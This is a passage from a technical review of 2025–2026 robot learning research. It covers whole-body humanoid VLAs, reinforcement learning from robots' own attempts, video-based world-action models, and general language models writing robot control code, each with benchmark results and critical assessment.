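The robot did worse when GR00T N1.5 output explicit body poses instead of the compressed format. It opened the bin in two of ten attempts rather than seven, and never completed the task with the can. Luo and colleagues think small errors in explicit poses grow into large tracking failures. SONIC tracked nearly all the recorded movements, so many of the remaining failures probably came from selecting the wrong movement rather than losing balance, though the two tests are too different to prove it.

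### WholeBodyVLA's walking tests

To reduce the cost of teaching a VLA when and where to walk, Jiang and colleagues recorded about 300 hours of video from head-mounted cameras as people approached objects, turned and squatted. They used the video to learn latent actions, which are codes for movement. A single set of codes for all movement worked less well, because the same change in the image can mean that an arm moved or that the whole body did. They therefore trained one set on the walking videos and another on robot recordings of handling objects. They trained the VLA to predict both sets, then trained it on 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each test task.

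The finished model runs at about 10 Hz on a workstation. It sends joint targets to the arms and a short command to a controller for the legs, which runs at 50 Hz on the robot:

$$u_t = [s_x, s_y, s_\psi, h^*], \qquad s_x, s_y, s_\psi \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

The first three values select walking forwards or backwards, stepping sideways and turning, with 0 meaning no movement in that direction. The last sets body height, so the robot can squat. Most earlier controllers took a target speed instead, which made it harder to stop precisely. In simulation, the robot ended up about 5 centimetres out of position after turning on the spot with the new controller, compared with 26 centimetres with one that tracked speed.

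The team tested the system on the X2, a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot. In bag packing, the robot grasps a paper bag, steps sideways to a carton, squats and puts the bag inside. In box loading, it squats to grasp a box, stands up, turns and puts the box on a cart. In cart pushing, it grips the handle of a 50-kilogram cart and pushes it several metres forward. The table shows how many of 25 attempts reached an intermediate goal and how many went on to complete the task.

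| System | Bag packing | Box loading | Cart pushing | Average over both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WholeBodyVLA | 23, then 13 | 19, then 17 | 23, then 22 | 78.0% |
| Modular system | 22, then 12 | 9, then 9 | 22, then 22 | 64.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 19, then 6 | 12, then 12 | 22, then 14 | 56.7% |

The averages count partial success. WholeBodyVLA completed 52 of 75 tasks, or 69%, compared with 57% for the modular system and 43% for OpenVLA-OFT, the stronger of two other VLAs. In the modular system, a person with a headset steered the walking and WholeBodyVLA took over to handle objects. Jiang and colleagues consider this close to the best a modular system could do. WholeBodyVLA's lead over the modular system comes almost entirely from box loading, so the evidence that one model should control both walking and grasping comes largely from that task.

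WholeBodyVLA's lead over OpenVLA-OFT is broader. Both systems started from the same base model and used the same leg controller, so the controller can't explain the difference. But WholeBodyVLA had also trained on a large AgiBot dataset, and a version without any latent-action training averaged only 39.3%. Switching to a controller that tracked speed lowered WholeBodyVLA's average to 54.0%, and it packed the bag only once in 25 attempts.

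### Gemini Robotics 2

Google's earlier models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a VLA that controls the whole body of Apollo 2, a newer Apptronik humanoid. When someone asks the robot to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to a table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. The model can also control SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and robots with two-fingered grippers.

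Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates from Google's charts. A single set of weights controlled all three set-ups:

| Robot | Results |
|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking up objects from a shelf 76.3%, a table 68.4%, the floor 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb 92%, tying a rubbish bag 44%, sealing a ziplock bag 40%, screwing in a bulb 36%, using a dustpan 32% |
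| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion 89.6%, sorting tools into kits 78.9%, general pick-and-place 74.2% |

The results for the five-fingered hand are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 attempts per task. If so, 36% is compatible with a true rate between about 18% and 57%, but the gap between screwing in a bulb and unscrewing one is too wide to be chance. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, suggests that screwing in is harder because the hand has to keep the bulb aligned while it turns. Utomo also concludes that the extra joints made fine work worse, but the figures can't show that because the hands and the grippers did different tasks. Google wrote that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". On its product page for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which followed in November 2026, Google claims human-level dexterity.

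Few companies publish such numbers. Utomo found no success rates for Helix 02, a model the American humanoid company Figure presented in January 2026. Figure did release a four-minute video of its robot working at a dishwasher.

A new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can direct any VLA and work out the next step while the robot is still moving. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it assigned video frames to the correct one of five stages of task progress 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, which could still make a cup overflow.

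Google also compared different ways of carrying out the planner's instructions. According to Utomo, the planner scored 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot and 74.0% when a person moved the robot by teleoperation. The 14-point gap does not measure the VLA's errors alone, because people can make up for a vague instruction. Better movements alone would not solve the problem, since the planner scored well below 100% even with a person in control.

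The planner can also coordinate several robots. In Google's demonstration, Apollo 2 works with a Franka Duo, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes two robots dividing a single task. This could let a humanoid fetch objects for a stationary robot with more reliable grippers, though a demonstration doesn't show how often the handover works.

A smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, runs without a network connection and can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind (2026) reports final success rates of 75.6% on a Dexmate robot, compared with 33.3% for the previous version, and 53.3% on the low-cost SO-101, compared with 6.7%.

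Parada acknowledges the robots still need to move faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that they pause to work out movements a person makes without thinking. In the same article, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, calls true dexterity a distant goal. Rao says people can adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently.

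## Learning from the robot's own attempts, late 2025 to 2026

Most of the models described so far learned from demonstrations and did not change after deployment. If a robot kept making the same mistake, such as dropping a sleeve, its developers had to record more demonstrations. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a VLA that improves by practising a task on real robots.

Copying demonstrations limits reliability, because the recordings contain few recoveries from mistakes. It also limits speed, because the policy takes on the pace of an operator steering two arms remotely. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) argue in *π\*0.6* that an expert operator who takes over mid-task can fix large mistakes but can't reliably improve subtler things such as speed.

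### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning (RL), which trained SONIC's balance controller in simulation, also uses the results of the robot's own attempts. With a real robot, an attempt to fold a shirt can take minutes, and someone has to put out the next shirt, so the method has to learn a lot from each attempt.

The reward is a score for each time step. Amin and colleagues use the same simple rule for every task:

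$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

C is a large constant, so a failed attempt gets a lower total than a slow success, and a quick success gets the highest. A person only has to label each attempt as a success or a failure.

The value V is the total reward the robot can expect from its current situation until the end of the attempt. Suppose the robot has spread out a shirt, and from similar positions it has usually needed another 60 seconds. Counted in seconds instead of steps, the value is −60. The advantage measures how much better or worse things went than the value predicted:

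$$\text{Adv}_t = r_t + \ldots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

During practice on a task, N is 50 steps, or one second at 50 Hz. If the grippers catch the shirt cleanly and the robot now needs 50 more seconds, the advantage is −1 − 50 + 60 = 9. If a sleeve slips and the robot now needs 85 more seconds, the advantage is −1 − 85 + 60 = −26. If the value estimates are good, the method can thus score every second of an attempt from one label at the end.

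### RECAP step by step

π\*0.6 learns with a method called RECAP. Its starting point is a VLA with a four-billion-parameter backbone and an action expert of 860 million parameters, pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, the researchers then go through these steps:

1. They train the model on demonstrations of the task, which gives it a first version of the skill.
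2. Robots attempt the task with this version. People label the outcomes, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
3. The researchers train a value function on all the data so far. This is a separate, smaller network that receives the images and the instruction and predicts how the attempt will turn out.
4. Software computes the advantage of every recorded action. It adds the text "Advantage: positive" to those above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. Human corrections always count as positive.
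5. The researchers train the VLA on all the data, good and bad, with this text as part of its input. They leave the text out 30% of the time, so the model also learns to act without it.

When the robot works, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". The researchers can then collect new attempts and repeat steps 2 to 5. Each time, they restart from the pretrained model, so that errors do not build up from one round to the next. In its announcement of the model, *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence compares the process to learning to build boxes from a teacher, who shows the technique and corrects mistakes before the learner practises alone.

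The researchers choose the threshold for "positive" separately for each task, so the label does not quite mean "better than expected". They usually set it so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they made the threshold stricter, so that only 10% did. Demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy for that task, so the stricter threshold favoured the fastest stretches.

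An invented example shows why the label changes the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot grasps shirts by the collar in 20% of the data and by the hem in 80%. Collar grasps are positive 80% of the time and hem grasps 20% of the time. Each kind then supplies 16% of the data as positive examples, so a model that receives "Advantage: positive" grasps the collar half the time instead of a fifth. The researchers can strengthen the effect with a factor β:

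$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o, \ell) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid o, \ell) \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o, \ell)}{\pi(a \mid o, \ell)} \right)^{\beta}$$

Setting β = 1 gives the policy with the label, and setting β = 2 raises the share of collar grasps in the example to 80%. Amin and colleagues mostly used β = 1 because high values can make movements too aggressive.

The formula can only make actions the policy might already take more or less likely. If no attempt or correction included a collar grasp, the robot could not learn to try one from the label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores little and relies on chance variation and human corrections to find new solutions.

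More common RL methods need the probability the policy gives an action, which flow matching does not readily provide. The researchers adapted one of them, PPO, and tried another method that gives better actions more weight in training. With the same data for T-shirts and shorts, policies trained by either method completed far fewer items per hour than the policy trained with RECAP.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

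The tests used a pair of six-jointed arms with two-fingered grippers. The researchers measured success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. An attempt that ran over the time limit counted as a failure. The table compares the finished model with the version trained only on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
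| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 attempts, 287 more with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, 429 more with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
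| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts, 360 more per round with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Most of the gain in espresso throughput must have come from speed. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90%, for example, would produce only an eighth more drinks at the same pace. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. Most of the remaining failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time.

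The T-shirt test is the clearest evidence that practice itself helps, because the training for it included no expert corrections. In the other three tests, the finished model had also trained on hundreds of attempts in which an expert stepped in, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from practice and how much from expert help.

Another test targeted a single recurring error. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues write that it learned this without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test.

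The robots also worked for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and robots in a factory assembled boxes for real packaging. Running time is a poor measure of reliability, though, because a robot could make drinks for 13 hours and still spoil one in ten.

### Learning from poor attempts in π0.7

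RECAP produced a specialist for each task. Five months later, Physical Intelligence combined several such skills in one model of about five billion parameters, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The company trained it on demonstrations, including failed ones, and on data from earlier models' attempts, including what π\*0.6 had collected during practice.

Training on such a mixture would normally teach a robot to fold shirts with average skill. To prevent this, the researchers attach a description to each recording that gives the episode's length to the nearest 500 time steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the episode. A complete input might combine the instructions to peel vegetables and pick up the peeler with a length of 8,000 steps (160 seconds at 50 Hz), a quality score of 5, and a label indicating no mistake.

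When π0.7 runs, its input always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and an episode length at the 15th percentile of the recorded episodes for that task, so that only 15% were faster. RECAP uses the same principle, but it scores each action with a value function based only on the outcome, whereas π0.7 relies on people to score quality and label mistakes.

To test the descriptions, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry demonstrations by speed and quality. They trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, each with and without descriptions. Models trained with descriptions improved each time data was added, even though the average quality of the data fell, while models trained without them could get worse. In another comparison, removing either the descriptions or the robots' own attempts from training lowered performance on the laundry, espresso and box tasks,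 most clearly in throughput.

The complete π0.7 did about as well as the π\*0.6 specialists on these tasks without separate training for each. Its throughput was higher on boxes and the harder laundry task. But it had learned partly from data those specialists collected, so its results do not show that developers can skip the practice.

### Pictures of the next step

An instruction such as "open the fridge door" does not specify where to hold the handle, so π0.7 can also receive subgoal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, including the position of the grippers.

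A separate model with 14 billion parameters, built from an image generator, produces these pictures from the current camera images and the next subtask. It makes new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four data-centre processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Only a quarter of the training examples include subgoal images, so π0.7 can also work without them.

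The images helped most when an instruction went against the training data. All the relevant recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to do the reverse, it needed the images to do the task well. Their explanation is that the image model has learned from far more than robot recordings, so it can draw a scene that no robot in the data produced.

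### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

The researchers also tested whether π0.7 could fold laundry with a robot for which they had no laundry data. Most of their folding data came from light arms mounted at one edge of a table. The test robot had two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, mounted at the sides of the table. Operators of the light robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but with the UR5e arms π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

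For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators teleoperated the same robot. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but had never folded a shirt with this one and got no warm-up.

| | Full success | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Ten operators, three attempts each | 80.6% | 90.9% |

An attempt counted as a success only if it earned full marks for three folds and the final appearance. The operators' figure can't be exact, since 24 successes in 30 attempts would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. With so few attempts, their true rate could be between about 61% and 92%. The operators were also using an awkward robot without practice, so the test does not show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person. It does suggest that developers could record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use the skill on industrial ones.

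Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% for tasks in the training data, but are 60–80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They add that the dataset is so large that they can't always tell whether a task is really new.

For longer new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person can talk the robot through each step. The researchers then use these spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks. After this training, the robot did about as well alone as with a person coaching it, and nobody had to record new movements.

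### How much help practice still needs

RECAP needs people to label outcomes, reset the scene and step in when things go wrong. In 2026, several groups tried to reduce this work or spread its benefits across more robots.

*RL Token* (2026), also from Physical Intelligence, presents a way to shorten practice. The method leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small additional policy, which receives a compact summary of what the VLA has computed. Physical Intelligence reports that minutes or hours of practice made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times as fast.

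When several robots share a policy, one robot's attempts can improve it for all of them. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries. Their average success rate reached 95%, with the largest gains on the longest tasks, but people still intervened during attempts.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) removes these interventions after an initial stage with demonstrations and corrections. Up to 96 robots practised five tasks with π0. When an attempt fails, software takes about three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. Unlike RECAP, this method never trains on the failed actions.

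The researchers tested each task 120 times on two robots that had not supplied training data, and success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. For packaging phones, failures in 120 attempts fell from 25 to 2. People still had to label every attempt and reset the scene afterwards. This work takes less skill than teleoperation, but it grows with the number of robots. If an attempt took two minutes, 96 robots would need 48 resets a minute.

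*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) addresses the need for people to reset the scene by letting the robot choose what to practise next. After putting a cup in a drawer, for example, it could practise taking it out. The system judges its own attempts, so it needed no human labels while it learned. Across eight tasks, success rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, people still had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, so the robot could not yet practise unattended overnight.

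These tests mostly measure improvement on the tasks the robots practised. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) found that practice in the simulated benchmark MolmoSpaces also improved performance on other tasks, and improved it more when the robot practised a wider variety of tasks. Methods that learned to estimate the value of actions improved performance on unpractised tasks much more than imitating successful attempts did. If this also holds for real robots, a fleet that only imitates its successes may gain less on new tasks than one that also learns to estimate the value of its actions.

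Others expect most practice to move into simulation, where resetting a task and labeling outcomes take little effort. Vedder, who worked on π0.7, predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot models will develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and RL in simulation afterwards. SONIC supports this view for balance, but a simulator for laundry or coffee would also have to reproduce how cloth bunches up and liquid pours, and a policy can learn to exploit any error in the simulator.

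## Models that predict video as well as actions, 2026

In 2026, several groups built robot policies on video generators instead of vision-language models. A video generator extends a picture into a short clip. It learns how things move from millions of recorded clips, so it can imitate cloth and liquids without equations written by an engineer. The resulting policies, called world-action models, predict both what the robot's cameras will see next and the movements that lead there.

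Captioned pictures teach a model what a shoelace is, and video also shows how the lace moves when someone pulls one end. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that VLAs lack this knowledge of how things move. A VLA can move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, but it can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data include that skill.

### Forward and inverse dynamics

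Suppose a cup stands 30 centimetres along a table, with the gripper touching its side. A forward dynamics model receives the current image and an action, such as moving the gripper 5 centimetres to the right, and predicts the next image, with the cup at 35 centimetres. An inverse dynamics model receives both images and infers the push that moved the cup. The forward model's task is usually harder, because it has to predict whether a full cup will slide or tip over, while the inverse model is given an image of the result.

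A VLA learns only the policy π(A_t | o_t). A world-action model learns a joint distribution over the action chunk and the future images O:

$$p(O, A_t \mid o_t) = p(O \mid o_t)\; p(A_t \mid o_t, O)$$

The first factor, video prediction, gives high probability to clips that match the instruction, such as clips in which a cup moves towards a plate when the instruction is to push it there. The second factor, inverse dynamics, predicts which commands produce the movement in a clip. Ye and colleagues reason that a pretrained video generator already does much of the video prediction, so the robot data mainly have to teach inverse dynamics and what the robot looks like.

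The same joint distribution also splits into a policy and a forward model:

$$p(O, A_t \mid o_t) = \pi(A_t \mid o_t)\; p(O \mid o_t, A_t)$$

Summing the joint probability over all possible futures gives π(A_t | o_t), the action distribution that a VLA learns. A world-action model can therefore learn from video and still, in principle, output actions without generating video.

### DreamZero

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA built DreamZero on Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. They added only small networks to handle joint angles and actions. The model uses flow matching to remove noise from the video and actions together, in 1.6-second chunks of 48 actions and eight video frames.

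The robot data came from about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms, in 22 places including homes, supermarkets and offices. The operators did varied, useful work rather than repeating set tasks. An average episode lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 subtasks.

A video generator that keeps extending its own output drifts, because each new frame builds on the errors in earlier ones. DreamZero avoids this by replacing its predicted frames with real camera images after the robot carries out a chunk of actions. If the model predicted the cup at 35 centimetres and the cup stopped at 33, the next prediction starts from 33.

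Slow computation was the main obstacle. A simple version on one processor took 5.7 seconds to compute a 1.6-second chunk of movement. Using two processors and reusing results that barely changed between denoising steps made it about five times as fast. More efficient code and low-precision arithmetic raised the speedup to almost 17 times. Cutting the remaining four denoising steps to one raised it to 38 times, or 150 milliseconds per chunk, so the robot can get about seven new chunks a second.

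With a single denoising step, the model must finalise its actions while the video is still mostly noise. On a table-clearing task, the ordinary model's average progress fell from 83% with four steps to 52% with one. A version trained to predict actions from very noisy video reached 74% with one step. DreamZero still needs two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre processors to run at 7 Hz, while Ye and colleagues say the fastest VLAs run at over 20 Hz on consumer cards.

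### Ironing, shoelaces and other unseen tasks

The researchers compared DreamZero with GR00T N1.6 and π0.5. For the AgiBot tests, they trained all three on the same 500 hours of data. They trained two versions of each VLA, one starting from a vision-language model with no robot training and the other from the VLA's official release, which had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. For the tests on a Franka arm, the models trained on DROID, a public dataset. The table shows average progress through the tasks, with partial credit.

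| Test | Attempts per model | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks in new places | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, unseen tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, unseen tasks | 40 | 49% | 33% |

The unseen AgiBot tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on them as the best VLA, and its highest score was 85.7%, for taking a hat off a mannequin. VLAs without earlier robot training made less than 1% progress. VLAs with that training often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them partial credit.

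Far fewer attempts ended in complete success. On the Franka's unseen tasks, DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5. With so few successes, the differences could be due to chance.

This comparison is valuable because few others train both kinds of model on equal robot data, but it did not give them equal computing. The researchers matched the number of training steps and the examples per step, and a step takes much more computing for a 14-billion-parameter video model than for a VLA a fraction of its size. They also trained a VLA of DreamZero's size without earlier robot training. It scored zero on easy pick-and-place, compared with 50% for DreamZero. VLAs do such tasks well after training on repeated demonstrations, so the varied recordings probably suited them badly. After further training on demonstrations of single tasks, DreamZero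 was about level with the pretrained VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables, and clearly ahead only at packing fruit.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video prediction, which the robot then followed. A five-billion-parameter version made more of these errors and scored 21% on the easy pick-and-place tasks. A better video generator should therefore make a better policy, but a clip can look right and still be too inaccurate to act on. If it shows the gripper closing on a lace that is actually a centimetre further away, the gripper will miss. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that DreamZero is weak at tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

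The model can also learn new tasks from video without recorded actions. After further training that included 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unseen tasks, its average progress on them rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video of another robot, it rose to 55.4%. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

### Choosing actions by their predicted value

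*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, describes a model that can compare several possible futures, whereas DreamZero predicts one and acts on it. The model starts from Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator with two billion parameters, and adds no new parts. The generator processes a clip as a series of compressed frames, so the researchers insert extra frames filled with copies of the joint angles, the actions or a value. One sequence holds the current state, an action chunk, the state after the chunk and the value of that state. The same network can act as a policy, a forward dynamics model or a value function, depending on which frames it receives and which it generates.

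To plan, the system goes through four steps:

1. The policy proposes several action chunks.
2. A second copy of the model predicts the resulting state three times for each chunk, and the value of each predicted state five times.
3. Software checks whether most of the 15 values point to success or failure, and averages only the values in the majority.
4. The robot carries out the chunk with the highest average.

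If ten values were 0.9 and five were 0.1, for example, the chunk would score 0.9, while a plain average would give 0.63.

A forward model trained only on successful demonstrations sees few examples of failure. When the robot opened a ziplock bag, the first version could predict that the slider would stay in the gripper when it actually slipped out. The researchers therefore trained the second copy on 648 recorded attempts by several policies. Planning then raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult ALOHA tasks, from especially hard starting positions. A variant that estimated the value from the current state and the action, without predicting the next state, did worse. But planning each two-second chunk takes about five seconds, during which the robot waits.

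Without planning, Cosmos Policy averaged 93.6% over 101 trials on four tasks, more than π0.5 and a version of OpenVLA-OFT. All three had trained on the same demonstrations, but the two VLAs also had earlier robot training. OpenVLA-OFT often reached between two sweets instead of towards one, much as a policy that averages different demonstrations would. In another test, a copy of Cosmos Policy that started from random weights scored 18.7 points lower at folding shirts, direct evidence that the video training helped.

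### Video models as a source of training data

A video generator can also produce training data for a robot, in which case it doesn't need to run while the robot works. NVIDIA presents DreamGen as a way to reduce the cost of teleoperation. Developers fine-tune the generator on videos of their robot. From a single image, it then produces clips of the robot doing new tasks, and another model infers the robot's actions from the clips. Developers train the policy on the clips and actions as if they were recordings of a real robot. Kadam and Parsa report that a humanoid learned 22 new behaviours this way, with teleoperation data for only one task. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Powers Humanoid Robot Industry With Cloud-to-Robot Computing Platforms for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA used the method to develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours.

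The policy can then be small and fast, because the slow video model generates its clips before the robot starts. But errors in those clips are harder to correct. DreamZero gets real images after each chunk, while a policy trained on a physically wrong clip, such as a cup passing through a plate, has nothing to correct what it learned.

### Cheaper predictions and better language

*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the systems that followed, many of which try to reduce computation. Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy train on video and actions together but can skip the video and output only actions when the robot runs. LingBot-VA computes while the robot moves, and ImageWAM replaces the video generator with an image editor. Kadam and Parsa's LeWAM predicts compact features instead of pixels and has only 0.4 billion trainable parameters. However,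 Ye and colleagues found that leaving out the video barely made DreamZero faster, because network size and the number of denoising steps account for most of the time.

Training on video does not by itself make a policy robust. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) compares models' scores on LIBERO, where most recent models are close to the maximum, with their scores on a version that changes conditions such as camera position, lighting and wording. Cosmos Policy fell from 98.5% to 82.4% and Fast-WAM from 97.6% to 50.0%, while π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 84.6%. The researchers' own model predicts future depth instead of ordinary images, because flat images do not show distances directly.

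Kadam and Parsa consider language the main weakness of world-action models, because video generators have not learned to reason about instructions. The LIBERO comparison shows no such weakness for simple commands. When the commands were reworded, Cosmos Policy succeeded 89.3% of the time and π0.5 86.5%. But these commands require little reasoning, unlike a request to sort rubbish by local rules. UniWAM, another model in Kadam and Parsa's survey, adds a separate reasoning module.

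VLAs have also come to use video prediction. GR-2 was trained to generate video before it learned actions, VLA-JEPA predicts features of future frames, and π0.7 can work from generated images of the next step. Lu and colleagues classify π0.7 as a kind of world-action model, while Kadam and Parsa treat it as a VLA. A comparison of "VLAs" with "world-action models" can therefore depend on how the models are classified. A model's label is less informative than what it was first trained on and whether it predicts images while the robot runs.

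### GR00T 2

NVIDIA has adopted the approach for its main robot model. *NVIDIA GR00T N1.7 goes commercial* (2026), an unsigned news item from May, reports that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, previewed a GR00T N2 with more than twice the task success of leading VLAs, due by the end of the year. On 9 November, NVIDIA introduced a world-action model called GR00T 2, which is probably the same model. NVIDIA's announcement, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), calls GR00T 2 open, but the weights were not yet available. On 18 November, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that they were due in December, with no licence announced.

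NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on far more video than there was in DreamZero's robot recordings. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, lists about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. As NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. This suggests that human video helps a world-action model, but it doesn't show that human video helps such a model more than it would help a VLA.

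Docca writes that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of them. This measure is generous because it requires only one success in many attempts. 易 reports that the average success rate without demonstrations was 40%. It rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, which take less than three minutes to record. A faster version computes each action prediction in about 124 milliseconds.

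For longer jobs, a separate reasoning model plans the steps and checks the results while GR00T 2 moves the arms. 易 reports that this combination assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each.

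## General language models that write robot code, 2026

When GR00T 2 assembled toys, a reasoning model planned the steps and a separate network moved the arms. During 2026, researchers found that a general-purpose language model could do simple tasks without such a network by writing the movement commands itself. Google had tried this in 2022 with *Code as Policies*, but VLAs overtook the approach. Unlike the text-only model of 2022, the general-purpose models of late 2026 use camera images, check the result of each movement and revise their plan.

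The improvement came within a few months. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported tests for Anthropic in which language models steered a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models chose each gripper movement themselves, the best one completed 5.5% of its attempts, and several completed none. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap arm with paintbrushes, and after five iterations it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a more informative test on a real arm. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

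Better coding explains part of the improvement. The evaluation firm Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between this rating and coding test scores across 21 language models, where 1 would mean an identical order. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both from November, rate far higher than their coding scores predict.

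### The mug and the napkin

In October, Google published a complete example in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), which gives the prompt used to have the general model Gemini 4 Argon control a simple arm. A mug lay on its side next to a crumpled napkin, and the model had to stand the mug up and put the napkin inside.

Argon works from an image from a camera on the arm's wrist. Before the model receives the image, software draws a grid on it, with a line every two centimetres and the table coordinates in yellow numbers. A cross marks the point where the fingers will meet, brackets show where the jaws will close, and a green line shows which way the object points. The model can therefore read a position off the image.

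A single image does not contain distances, so the grid is only correct at one height. If the camera is at horizontal position x_c and height z_c, and its line of sight shifts sideways by s centimetres for every centimetre it descends, it reaches height z at

$$x = x_c + s\,(z_c - z)$$

If the camera is 20 centimetres above the table and s is 0.5, a spot 1.5 centimetres above the table is 9.25 centimetres to the side of the camera. A mug's rim 9.5 centimetres above the table that appears at the same point in the image is only 5.25 centimetres to the side. A model that read the rim's position from the table grid would send the gripper four centimetres too far. One of the available functions avoids this error by converting a point in the image to table coordinates for a height that the model specifies.

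On each turn, Argon writes one sentence about what it sees, followed by a command. A typical attempt goes like this:

1. The command "look_at" moves the camera over part of the table and returns a new annotated image.
2. The command "grasp" takes a position, a height and two angles for the gripper. Ordinary control software works out the joint movements.
3. The model examines a new image. If the arm's status is "grasp_failed", it looks at the object again and tries a corrected grasp.
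4. The command "place" puts the object down at given coordinates. Another version lowers it until it touches something.

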